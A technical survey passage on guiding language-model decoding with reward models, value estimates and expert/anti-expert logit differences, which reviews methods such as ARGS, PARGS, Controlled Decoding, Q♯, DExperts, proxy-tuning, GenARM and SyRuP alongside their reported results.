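Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, give an example where the choice between two prefixes depends on whether a prefix is valued by the mean or the maximum reward of its possible endings. After prefix A, the base model writes an ending with reward 6 half the time and an ending with reward −6 the other half. After prefix B, it always writes an ending with reward 4. A decoder that uses the mean chooses B (4 versus 0), while one that uses the maximum chooses A (6 versus 4).

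The soft value of A depends on β, but the soft value of B is always 4. The table gives the probability of choosing A under each kind of score, assuming the base model is equally likely to begin with A or B.

| β | Soft value of A | Choosing A, soft value | Choosing A, mean | Choosing A, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.70 | 44% | 40% | 55% |
| 0.34 | 4.01 | 50% | 20% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 4.62 | 58% | 12% | 73% |
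| 1 | 5.31 | 79% | 2% | 88% |

The exact rule switches from B to A near β = 0.34 because guidance continues after the first choice. At that β, guidance after A makes the good ending 59 times as likely as the bad one, so the expected reward is 5.80. Subtracting the KL penalty of 1.79 for steering away from the bad ending leaves 4.01. The mean doesn't reflect this because it is calculated as if the base model will finish the text without guidance.

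Rashid and colleagues use the example to criticise methods that score prefixes by their mean reward. They also argue that a value shouldn't depend on the base model at all, because the base model is what needs improving. Their objection to the mean is sound whenever β is above 0.34, but the general claim is too strong if the aim includes staying close to the base model. Suppose the base model writes the good ending after A only 1% of the time. The maximum is still 6, but the exact rule now prefers B until β reaches about 2.3, and at β = 1 the probability of choosing A falls from 79% to 7%. If the good ending has a chance of one in a million, the rule prefers B until β reaches about 6.9. Favouring an ending that the base model almost never writes means moving far from the base model, which the KL penalty is there to limit, so the base model's preferences stop mattering only when there is no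 penalty.

A value that doesn't depend on the base model still has a practical advantage, because one expert could then guide several base models without retraining. This is one reason FaRMA, the system in the same paper, trains its expert towards the maximum.

### Scoring prefixes with an ordinary reward model

The easiest substitute is a reward model trained only on complete responses. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) trained one in the usual way on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people marked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The reward model picked the preferred response in 74.6% of held-out pairs. ARGS then follows the same steps as RAD, except that its main version takes the token with the highest total instead of sampling.

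With LLaMA-7B as the base model and k = 10, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding. The same reward model guided and scored the text, so some gain is unsurprising. In a separate, more informative comparison, GPT-4 rated the ARGS response as better or equally good on 64% of 300 randomly sampled prompts.

The average reward rose with the guidance weight up to a point and then fell. Exact soft values can't produce such a fall, because under the exact rule the expected reward never decreases as β grows. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward, which would mean that the prefix scores did not reliably predict the final score.

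Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that training gives no reason to expect reliable forecasts. Their theorem states that a reward model with the lowest possible loss on complete responses may assign any score whatever to a prefix. The proof has three steps:

1. Write the score of every text as a sum of contributions, one per token. The score of the first $i$ tokens is then the sum of the first $i$ contributions.
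2. The Bradley–Terry loss contains only the scores of complete responses, so it depends on each response's total and not on how the total builds up.
3. Pick any scores for the unfinished versions of a response. Set each contribution to the difference between neighbouring scores, and let the last token contribute whatever is needed to reach the original total. The total hasn't changed, so neither has the loss.

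In the extreme case, the reward model returns 0 for every prefix and the correct reward for every complete response. Its training loss is perfect, but a decoder guided by it would write exactly like the base model until the last token.

The theorem shows what the loss allows, which may be far from what a trained network does. A network that has learned to recognise a rude response will probably recognise a rude half-response too, and the gains from ARGS suggest that this happens. The theorem also doesn't apply to RAD, because RAD's loss covers every prefix, although the 2024 paper at one point groups RAD with ARGS.

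A small experiment in the same paper tested real scores on 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The team divided the pairs into four groups, cut three of them at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, and left the fourth whole. Two people then picked the more promising text in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs, but only on 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is no better than chance. Each group had only about ten pairs, minus ties, and people may also be poor judges of a quarter of a summary. The experiment supports the worry but doesn't show how bad the scores are.

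### Predicting how the text will end

A score for prefixes doesn't have to come from a reward model. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, had already used a classifier that reads an unfinished text and estimates the probability that the finished text will have some attribute $a$, such as formality. Bayes' rule then gives the next token:

$$P(v \mid s, a) \;\propto\; P(v \mid s)\, P(a \mid s, v)$$

FUDGE multiplies the base model's probability for each of its top 200 tokens by the classifier's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is a special case of the exact rule. If $e^{\beta r}$ is 1 for texts with the attribute and 0 for all others, its average over the continuations is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. FUDGE would therefore be exact with a perfect classifier and the full vocabulary. Yang and Klein point out that multiplying the classifier's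 logits by a constant can strengthen the control, but that the result no longer follows from Bayes' rule.

They trained the classifier on labelled prefixes, as Deng and Raffel later did for RAD. In their poetry experiment, the training texts were 10 million passages written by the base model, GPT-2 Medium, so the classifier learned how that model's texts tend to end. The model was given the first line of a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet and had to write the second. The new line had to have ten syllables in the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. FUDGE used a separate predictor for each of these three requirements and added their log-probabilities, which assumes the requirements are independent.

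FUDGE met all three constraints in 44% of cases. GPT-2 alone and PPLM never did, and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task managed 21%. Shakespeare scored only 45%, because the automatic checker was narrow. Perplexity rose from 44 with GPT-2 alone to 71 with FUDGE. One of the successful lines shows how a forecast differs from a check of the text so far. The line had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables, FUDGE could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" landed on the tenth. "Pretty" doesn't rhyme with "fear", but it scores well because a rhyme can follow it in the right place.

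### Averaging over the base model's continuations

Most rewards are matters of degree, and for these the usual substitute is the mean. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value of a prefix as the average reward of the responses that the base model would write from there. Their token-level rule is RAD's, with this mean as the score. (A second form of the method chooses among sampled blocks of text.)

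Mudgal and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal for a narrower aim, which is to maximise the improvement from changing the next token minus the KL penalty for that token. The improvement is calculated assuming that the base model finishes the response alone. They acknowledge that this is more restrictive than optimising whole responses. This distinction is missing from some other papers. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, present the same formula as the solution to the whole-response problem, and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) still gives the expected future reward as the closed-form answer.

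There are three ways to train an expert to predict the mean:

- CD-FUDGE, the simpler of the two methods in Controlled Decoding, samples a complete response from the base model, obtains its reward, and trains the expert to predict that number from every prefix of the response. As with RAD, the squared-error loss makes the best prediction for a shared beginning an average, here over the base model's own endings.
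- CD-Q uses the fact that the mean value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It trains each prediction to match that average, and trains the prediction for a complete response to match the reward. The training texts can come from anywhere, but the procedure needs the base model's probabilities at every step.
- Value Augmented Sampling, or VAS, uses temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that corrects each prediction using later ones. Han and colleagues sample responses from the base model, score them, and train each prediction towards a mixture of the final reward and the expert's own predictions a few tokens further on.

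Learning from later predictions reduces noise, since a single final reward is weak evidence of an early prefix's value, but it also spreads errors in later predictions to earlier ones. Rashid et al. (2024) treat CD-FUDGE and CD-Q as about equally good.

VAS also differs from RAD in how it treats tokens outside the top k. RAD rules them out, while VAS gives them the average value of the k tokens it scored, so they keep roughly their usual chance of being chosen. In a summarisation test with a LLaMA model, GPT-4 preferred VAS to FUDGE in about 60% of comparisons. Han and colleagues credit the value estimate, but the two experts also had different training data. FUDGE's classifier learned from human labels, and the VAS expert learned from a reward model's scores for the base model's own responses.

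Zhou and colleagues built an example in which the difference between the mean and the soft value matters. The left branch of a tree always leads to a reward of 0.1. In the right branch, the base model reaches a reward of 1 with probability 5% and otherwise gets 0. The means are 0.1 and 0.05, so a decoder that uses them goes left, and raising β makes it more certain to go left. The exact rule goes right once β passes about 1.4. If the base model is equally likely to start with either branch, then at β = 10 the exact rule goes right almost every time and almost always picks the path to the reward of 1.

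Their own method, Q♯, trains the expert to predict the distribution of rewards that the base model would get by continuing a prefix. A program can compute the soft value for any β from that distribution, so the same expert works for every strength of guidance. For mathematics problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the distribution reduces to the probability $p$ of a correct answer. The exact rule then multiplies a token's probability by $1 + p(e^\beta - 1)$.

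Q♯ also collects its training data differently. The guided model writes a response up to a random point, the base model finishes it, and the expert learns from the result. The expert therefore sees prefixes that arise in guided decoding but would be rare in training data taken only from the base model's own responses.

Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯ with Controlled Decoding (CD) on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, using an expert with about a billion parameters.

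| Base model and test | Correct, unguided | Correct, CD | Correct, Q♯ | KL divergence, CD | KL divergence, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The differences in accuracy are small, amounting to 11 and 7 of the 500 problems in the MATH test. They may not come from the soft value at all, because Q♯ also has a different loss and a second round of data collection. In Zhou and colleagues' validation runs on GSM8K, replacing the squared error with the distributional loss added 0.9 points, and the second round added another 1.2.

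The difference in KL divergence is much larger, which follows from the formulas. Suppose that one token leads to a correct answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5. At β = 10, the setting used for Q♯, the exact rule shifts the odds between them by a factor of 1.8. The mean-based rule shifts them by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, which is too much for a choice that the model could easily recover from. Zhou and colleagues found that as they increased β, CD's divergence rose steeply and its accuracy eventually fell below that of the unguided model.

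So the mean is a reasonable substitute when β is low, or when the candidates' final rewards are about equally uncertain, since only differences between the candidates matter. It is a poor substitute when guidance is strong and the reward is all-or-nothing.

### Comparing unfinished responses

Rashid and colleagues (2024) propose a different remedy for the arbitrary scores in ARGS. Their system, PARGS, keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but applies it to prefixes. They cut the preferred and rejected responses after the same number of tokens and train the reward model to score the preferred response's prefix higher. Using every possible cut would take a lot of compute, so they sample some of them. In the summarisation task, adding more pairs brought no noticeable improvement once the set of cut pairs was about 1.5 times as large as the original dataset.

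The label is only a guess, because two responses often begin equally well and differ in quality only later. With enough data, the errors average out. Rashid and colleagues prove that the difference between two prefixes' scores then reflects the probability, in the preference data, that a response beginning with the first prefix beats one beginning with the second. As with RAD, the score therefore depends on how responses in the dataset end rather than how the base model would finish them.

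Their 2025 paper gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose the best response and two bad ones share an opening, and a mediocre response starts differently. The dataset contains three comparisons: the best response beats the mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats each of the bad ones. The shared opening has won one comparison in three, so PARGS scores it below the mediocre response's opening. Adding more bad responses with the shared opening would lower its score further, even though it could still lead to the best response.

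The 2024 paper compared the training methods on several tasks and scored the outputs with a separate reward model. When GPT-2 Large summarized Reddit posts, the average reward was 2.36 for PARGS, 1.57 for ARGS, 0.32 for CD and −0.11 without guidance. The standard errors were between 0.2 and 0.33, so PARGS's lead is clear. On the HH-RLHF conversations with Llama-2-7B, PARGS again had the highest average reward among these methods, but its lead over ARGS and CD was not statistically significant.

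An English-to-German translation test compared only the greedy versions. Gemma-2B was both the base model and the starting point for the reward model, and each training pair consisted of a machine translation and its corrected version. The test used BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, unguided | 31.7 ± 3.6 |
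| ARGS | 29.4 ± 3.4 |
| PARGS, greedy version | 33.2 ± 3.5 |

The results fall in the order the theory predicts, with translations worse under arbitrary prefix scores and better under trained ones. But the error bars are wider than any gap between neighbouring results, so we can't conclude from this test that ARGS harms translation or that PARGS improves it.

Even a perfectly trained PARGS would not sample from the optimum for whole responses. Rashid and colleagues call that optimum the RLHF policy, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that aims for it. Their argument imagines stopping every response after $i$ tokens and treating the result as complete. The best distribution over these short texts is

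$$\pi_i(s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\, e^{\beta r(s)}$$

There is one such policy for each length. The probability that PARGS gives to the next token $v$ is proportional to $\pi_i(s,v)/\pi_{i-1}(s)$, a ratio of two different policies. If both described the same distribution over full responses, the probability of a prefix under $\pi_{i-1}$ would have to equal the total probability of its one-token extensions under $\pi_i$. Up to a constant that is the same for all prefixes of that length, this requires

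$$e^{\beta r(s)} = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\, e^{\beta r(s,v)}$$

PARGS's training doesn't enforce this equation, and its loss doesn't contain the base model. Rashid and colleagues conclude that PARGS corresponds to no single RLHF policy, and they accept this in exchange for a method that is fast enough to use.

The conclusion holds for their reward model but not for token-level guidance in general, because soft values satisfy the equation by definition. It follows, as *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) explains, that the log of the ratio between a token's probability under the optimal model and under the base model equals β times the change in soft value from adding that token. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, and these logs add up to β times the final reward, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. With other scores, the intermediate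 values don't cancel, so the decoder rewards the partial texts along the way as well as the finished response.

### Borrowing values from an aligned model

Another way around the problem is to have a model that has already had preference training write the continuations. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) observe in *Transfer Q*\* that many such models are freely available, often trained with DPO. For each of ten candidate tokens, their method has such a model write one complete continuation, then scores the candidate by the reward of the finished text. This avoids training a value model but requires ten full continuations for every output token.

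The objection to the mean doesn't apply to this score, which is calculated on the assumption that the rest of the text will be written well. In the example with prefixes A and B, a model trained to the optimum at β = 0.34 would average 5.80 after A, while the base model averages 0. But 5.80 is above the soft value of 4.01, because the average leaves out the aligned model's KL penalty. Chakraborty and colleagues don't count this as an error, because they want to estimate the highest expected reward with no penalty. Their decoder also takes its candidates and their probabilities from the aligned model, so strictly speaking it improves a fine-tuned model rather than replacing fine-tuning.

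If the available model was trained for a different reward from the one the user wants, the method multiplies the reward of each continuation by a weight. The weight is higher for continuations that a model trained on the user's reward would be more likely to write than the available model is. Because the optimum has an exact formula, the weight can be computed from the difference between the two rewards, up to a normalising constant.

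In three setups with 300 prompts each, GPT-4 judged the method's output to be at least as good as Controlled Decoding's in 65% to 67% of cases. The original Controlled Decoding code was unavailable, so the baseline was an approximation without a trained value model. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how the method would perform against the full version.

### Small errors in long texts

Every score that a decoder can practically compute is an estimate, and a long response uses hundreds of them. Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors can build up, using a base model that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, with the aim of avoiding c. The estimated value is exact except when the latest letter is a, when it is too high by a fraction ε. A correct sampler would use a and b equally often, but with ε = 0.1 the guided decoder picks a 52.4% of the time. This bias is hard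 to detect over 10 letters. Over 10,000 letters, the decoder writes about 5,240 a's, while a correct sampler would almost always write between 4,850 and 5,150. The mismatch between the two distributions grows with ε times the square root of the length.

In a second example, the value estimate lags one token behind, so it reflects everything except the candidate itself. All candidates then get the same score, and the estimate can't help choose the next token, even if it is quite accurate as a forecast. Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is a decoder that can go back and erase tokens, because a late estimate is still useful for undoing a bad choice.

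They also identify a case in which errors don't build up with length, which is when the estimated values are wrong for the intended reward but exactly right for some other reward. The decoder then samples correctly from a slightly wrong target. Ordinary regression on separate prefixes doesn't guarantee this, because its loss doesn't tie the score of a prefix to the scores of its extensions.

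## Using other language models as the expert

A language model scores every candidate token at once, so it can serve as the expert if its scores reflect the property a user wants. A single model's probabilities mostly reflect which words are common, so many of these methods compare two models that differ mainly in that property. A word is evidence for or against the property only if the two models give it different probabilities, and a larger difference is stronger evidence.

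### GeDi: a classifier made from language models

FUDGE multiplies the base model's probability for a token by a classifier's estimate that the text will have an attribute $a$. Ben Krause and colleagues showed how to get that estimate from a language model in *GeDi* (2020). They trained a small model on labelled texts with the label placed in front. Depending on the label, the same network then models texts with the attribute ($P^+$) or texts without it ($P^-$). If both kinds of text are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

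$$P(a \mid s,v) = \frac{P^+(s,v)}{P^+(s,v) + P^-(s,v)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P^+(s)}{P^-(s)} + \log\frac{P^+(v \mid s)}{P^-(v \mid s)}\right)$$

where $s$ is the prefix and $v$ the candidate token. The first logarithm is the evidence from the prefix, which is the same for every candidate. The second is the evidence that the candidate adds. GeDi raises this probability to the power β and multiplies it by the base model's probability, as in FUDGE.

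If the prefix is neutral, a token four times as likely under $P^+$ as under $P^-$ gets 0.8, and a token with the opposite ratio gets 0.2. But if the prefix already favours the attribute by 99 to 1, the same two tokens get 0.998 and 0.961, so the guidance almost disappears. GeDi reduces this effect by dividing the log ratios by the length of the text. In the original tests, a guide with 345 million parameters steered GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion.

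### DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, left out the classification step. Their method uses an expert, a language model fine-tuned on desirable text, and an anti-expert, fine-tuned on undesirable text. With $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ for the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the rule is

$$P'(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \beta\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)_v$$

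(They write α for β. Troshin and colleagues credit GeDi to Liu's team and DExperts to Krause's, but the original papers show the reverse.)

Here is a made-up example with three candidates after "My boss is", where the aim is to avoid insults:

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Log of the ratio | New, β = 1 | New, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
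| stupid | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| here | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Since logits are log-probabilities plus a constant that cancels in the softmax, the rule is the same as

$$P'(v) \;\propto\; P(v)\left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{\beta} = P(v)\,\exp\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)$$

This is RAD's formula with the log-probability ratio as the reward. At β = 1, "kind" has a weight of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, "stupid" has 0.125 and "here" has 0.3. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities in the table.

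"Here" is the expert's most probable word, but it gains nothing because the anti-expert gives it the same probability. Without the anti-expert, multiplying the base and expert probabilities would make "here" the most likely choice, at 0.54. Liu, Sap and colleagues therefore trained both models on the same kind of text, because subtraction then cancels much of what the two training sets have in common, such as the style of internet comments. They used online comments from Jigsaw, about 160,000 toxic ones for the anti-expert and 1.4 million harmless ones for the expert.

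With GPT-2 Large as the base model and β = 2, average maximum toxicity, measured with the 2021 version of Perspective, fell from 0.527 to 0.314, while perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4. Experts built from GPT-2 Small reduced toxicity just as well, but perplexity was higher, at 38.2. Fine-tuning for three minutes on only about 650 comments was enough to reduce toxicity to roughly GeDi's level.

Using only the anti-expert, with the base model in the expert's place, still lowered toxicity to 0.352, but perplexity rose to 52.0. It worked badly for sentiment. After a negative prompt, steering away from negative text made only 4% of continuations positive, compared with 36% when the method also had a positive expert. Text that isn't negative may be neutral, so an anti-expert alone does little to steer the model toward positive text.

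### Proxy-tuning: copying the effect of fine-tuning

The two models in the difference can represent something other than good and bad text. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used a small fine-tuned model as the expert and the same model before fine-tuning as the anti-expert. The difference between their logits captures what fine-tuning changed, and the paper's method, proxy-tuning, adds it to the logits of a larger, untuned model. The main experiments set β to 1.

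The models were from Meta's Llama 2 family. The expert was the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the anti-expert was the untuned 7B model, and the two base models had 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. The last column below shows what share of the gap between the untuned 70B model and Meta's 70B chat model proxy-tuning closed.

| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
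|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions), win rate | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 97% |
| GSM8K (word problems), correct | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic outputs (lower is better) | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions), multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers both true and informative | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 121% |

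Liu, Han and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closes an average of 88.1% of the gap at 70B and 91.1% at 13B, though the figures in the table average 87%. These averages make the method look better than it is, because the untuned model hardly responds to instructions and almost any chat model would close most of the gap. By the same measure, the 7B chat model closes 76% on its own, so the large base model adds about 11 percentage points. On GSM8K, proxy-tuning leaves almost half the gap.

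On TruthfulQA, 92% of the proxy-tuned model's written answers were true, compared with 86% for the directly fine-tuned 70B chat model. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that direct fine-tuning may damage some of a model's knowledge, while proxy-tuning leaves the weights unchanged. When they increased the guidance strength β from 0.2 to 2 on the 13B model, answers became steadily more truthful, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger guidance makes the model decline to answer more often.

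Proxy-tuning worked less well for programming. The expert was a 7B Code Llama model trained on Python, and a problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts passed. On CodexEval, guidance raised the 70B model's score from 62.0% to 70.7%, but the small expert alone scored 68.9% and the directly tuned 70B model scored 89.2%. On DS-1000, another coding test, the guided 70B model scored 50.6%, below the small expert's 53.6%. A user with a good small specialist may therefore gain little by adding a large general model.

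Proxy-tuning did better on narrower tasks, closing an average of 87% of the gap at 70B with experts fine-tuned on trivia questions or on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the guided model got 53.9% right, compared with 40.6% for its expert and 67.9% for a directly tuned 70B model. Nearly all the guided model's answers also followed the training data's unusual format, which puts four hash signs before the final result, so the difference in logits can evidently make very unlikely tokens the most likely ones.

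The method can work with a commercial model if the provider reveals some probabilities. Liu, Han and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5, which returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the expert alone scored 37.2%. They had trained the expert on articles retrieved for those questions, so an expert trained on general news might help less.

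The models must share a vocabulary unless the decoder works in bytes, because the rule adds logits token by token. The byte-level method in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* used the difference between the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B to steer Llama 3.1 8B. The steered model consistently beat both the unguided Llama model and the small tuned expert. Adding logits in this way can also weaken a model's safety training.

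### Emulated fine-tuning: why the difference works

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had published the same formula three months earlier, with a justification from reinforcement learning. Any fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ can be written as its starting model reweighted by a reward:

$$\pi_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)}, \qquad r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

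So the fine-tuned model is the best distribution for that reward with a KL penalty, whatever its training method. If the base model and the anti-expert are the same, they cancel and the formula returns the fine-tuned model exactly. Replacing the base with a larger model applies the small model's reward to a model with more knowledge.

The method becomes an approximation when the small model's log ratios are applied to a larger model. Mitchell and colleagues normalize the probabilities at every token, while the exact formula normalizes them once over all complete responses. The two give the same result when the models are the same size, because the log ratios are then exact changes in soft value. A larger model would continue the text differently, so the small model's ratios may not match the larger model's changes in soft value.

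Mitchell and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, steering base models of 65 to 180 billion parameters with pairs of 7B models. GPT-4 graded the answers to 256 prompts from the HH-RLHF conversations and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Their scale for the gap is stricter than proxy-tuning's because 0 is the small fine-tuned model's score and 1 is the large fine-tuned model's. On average across the three families, guidance achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy and a smaller share of the improvement in helpfulness.

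Mitchell and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding the effect of fine-tuning a large model to a small base model. This improved helpfulness more than accuracy. They conclude that a model's factual knowledge comes mainly from the scale of its original training, and its helpfulness from the scale of fine-tuning. This conclusion relies on GPT-4 as a fact-checker. GPT-4's judgments of whether an answer contained an error matched those of human annotators only 61% of the time, but when the researchers examined 30 of the disagreements, they judged GPT-4 correct in 77% of them.

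For most tokens, the combined model's probabilities were close to those of the small fine-tuned model alone, so Mitchell and colleagues used the small model to speed up generation. It drafts several tokens, the other two models check them together, and the decoder goes back to the first disagreement. This made the guided 70B Llama 2 about 2.5 times faster without changing its output.

### GenARM: training the expert for the job

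Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning need a suitable pair of models. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a single expert from preference data. Their reward model is itself a next-token distribution $\pi_r$, and the reward of a response is the log-probability that it assigns to the whole text:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training applies the usual Bradley–Terry loss to these totals. Each term in the sum then serves as the score of one token, so the decoding rule is

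$$P'(v) \;\propto\; P(v)\,\pi_r(v \mid s)^{\beta}$$

The loss resembles DPO's but leaves out the reference model, so the expert isn't tied to a particular base model.

Unlike the prefix scores in ARGS, GenARM's token scores must be the logarithms of probabilities that sum to 1 at each step. Xu and colleagues prove that every reward has exactly one equivalent of this form, which differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. The rewards of all complete responses therefore determine the token scores.

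The GenARM paper also concludes that the expert can guide a base model towards any distribution that an ordinary reward model could. The proof covers distributions over whole responses, but GenARM samples one token at a time. Like PARGS, it will therefore generally miss the exact optimum, even with a perfectly trained expert.

The first experiment compared methods on 300 HH-RLHF prompts, using a supervised fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as the base model. With GPT-4 as the judge, GenARM won 48% of its comparisons with a DPO-trained version of the model and lost 45%, so the two were about equal. ARGS won only 24% of its comparisons with DPO.

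The second experiment used a 7B expert to guide Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All three were already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the gap between each model and its DPO-trained version reflected only the benefit of DPO. Xu and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares pairs of answers, to measure win rates against the 7B Tulu model on 805 prompts. GenARM had a higher win rate than DPO at 7B, nearly matched it at 13B, and closed more than 70% of the gap at 70B.

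The last result depends on which model's answers are used for comparison. Against GPT-4's answers, GenARM closed about 50% of the 70B gap, or just over 60% after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. With that correction, best-of-16 did better than both GenARM and the 70B DPO model, which Xu and colleagues attribute to best-of-16's short answers. GenARM won when they compared it directly with best-of-16.

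### Several experts with separate weights

Since the scores are added together, a decoder can use several experts and give each its own weight:

$$P'(v) \;\propto\; P(v) \prod_i \pi_i(v \mid s)^{w_i}$$

A user can change the balance between aims without retraining. Mitchell and colleagues trained one Llama 2 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed their rewards in varying proportions. Shifting the weight between them produced a smooth trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Applying the mixtures to the 70B base model gave more helpful answers for the same rate of harmful ones.

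Xu and colleagues did the same with two GenARM experts and Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. When GPT-4 graded responses to 500 prompts, the mixture gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of separately trained models. It did about as well as reinforcement learning, which needs a new training run for every balance of the two. The experts' weights are hard to interpret because each expert has its own scale. Here the helpfulness weight ran from 0 to 1 and the harmlessness weight from 5 to 0, so equal weights would not have meant equal influence.

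When experts favour different tokens, the product favours tokens to which none of them assigns a very low probability. Suppose a reply could begin with "Sure", "Sorry" or "Perhaps", and the base model assigns all three equal probability. The helpful expert gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, while the harmless expert gives 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. With a weight of 0.5 on each expert, the result is 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. "Perhaps" is the most likely opening, though neither expert gives it the highest probability. Stronger guidance makes this compromise more likely, and raising both weights to 5 increases its probability to 0.90.

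A compromise may be what the user wants. Xu and colleagues asked models how to post tweets that look as if they came from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness explained how, and one trained only for harmlessness refused. GenARM, with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account. But the formula doesn't guarantee that a mixture of two sensible answers will be sensible, since neither expert has learned what a good compromise looks like.

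Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PARM* that separately trained experts can conflict in this way and miss the balance the user asked for. They instead train one reward model on all the aims together, with the desired balance as an additional input. A small matrix inside the model changes with that balance, while the other parameters stay the same. They report that PARM follows the requested balance more closely than GenARM. It also needs only one expert for any number of aims, and a 7B version can guide a 65B base model. *UniARM* (2026), a later single-model design for several aims, describes GenARM as mixing the outputs of separate models and PARM as mixing parameters within one.

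### SyRuP: using the effect of a system prompt

The expert and anti-expert can even be the same model reading different prompts. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, use this to make models follow their system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer sets before a conversation begins. SyRuP adds two terms to the logit of each of the ten most likely tokens and picks the token with the highest total:

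$$z(v) + \lambda_r\, r(v) + \lambda_c\,\big(z(v) - z_{\text{neutral}}(v)\big)$$

A small network computes the learned reward $r$ from the base model's internal representations, with the system prompt kept separate from the rest of the text. Kim and colleagues trained this network on about 65,000 preference pairs. The last term is how much the system prompt shifts the base model's logits relative to a neutral placeholder. Computing it takes a second run of the base model but no training. In the main tests, λ_r was 0.05 and λ_c was 2.

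The table shows results on two benchmarks. In Multifaceted-Bench, GPT-4o mini scores how well a response follows its system prompt, from 1 to 5. IFEval uses a program to check whether a response follows instructions, such as a required format.

| Base model | Multifaceted-Bench: unguided | GenARM | SyRuP | IFEval: unguided | GenARM | SyRuP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.25 | 3.74 | 3.95 | 31.5% | 41.0% | 41.2% |
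| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.81 | 4.08 | 4.23 | 62.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.91 | 4.18 | 4.32 | 65.3% | 71.4% | 71.2% |

SyRuP had the highest average score on Multifaceted-Bench for all three models, and a second judge, DeepSeek-V3, ranked the methods it graded in the same order. On IFEval, which is less similar to the training data, SyRuP and GenARM scored almost the same on two of the three models.

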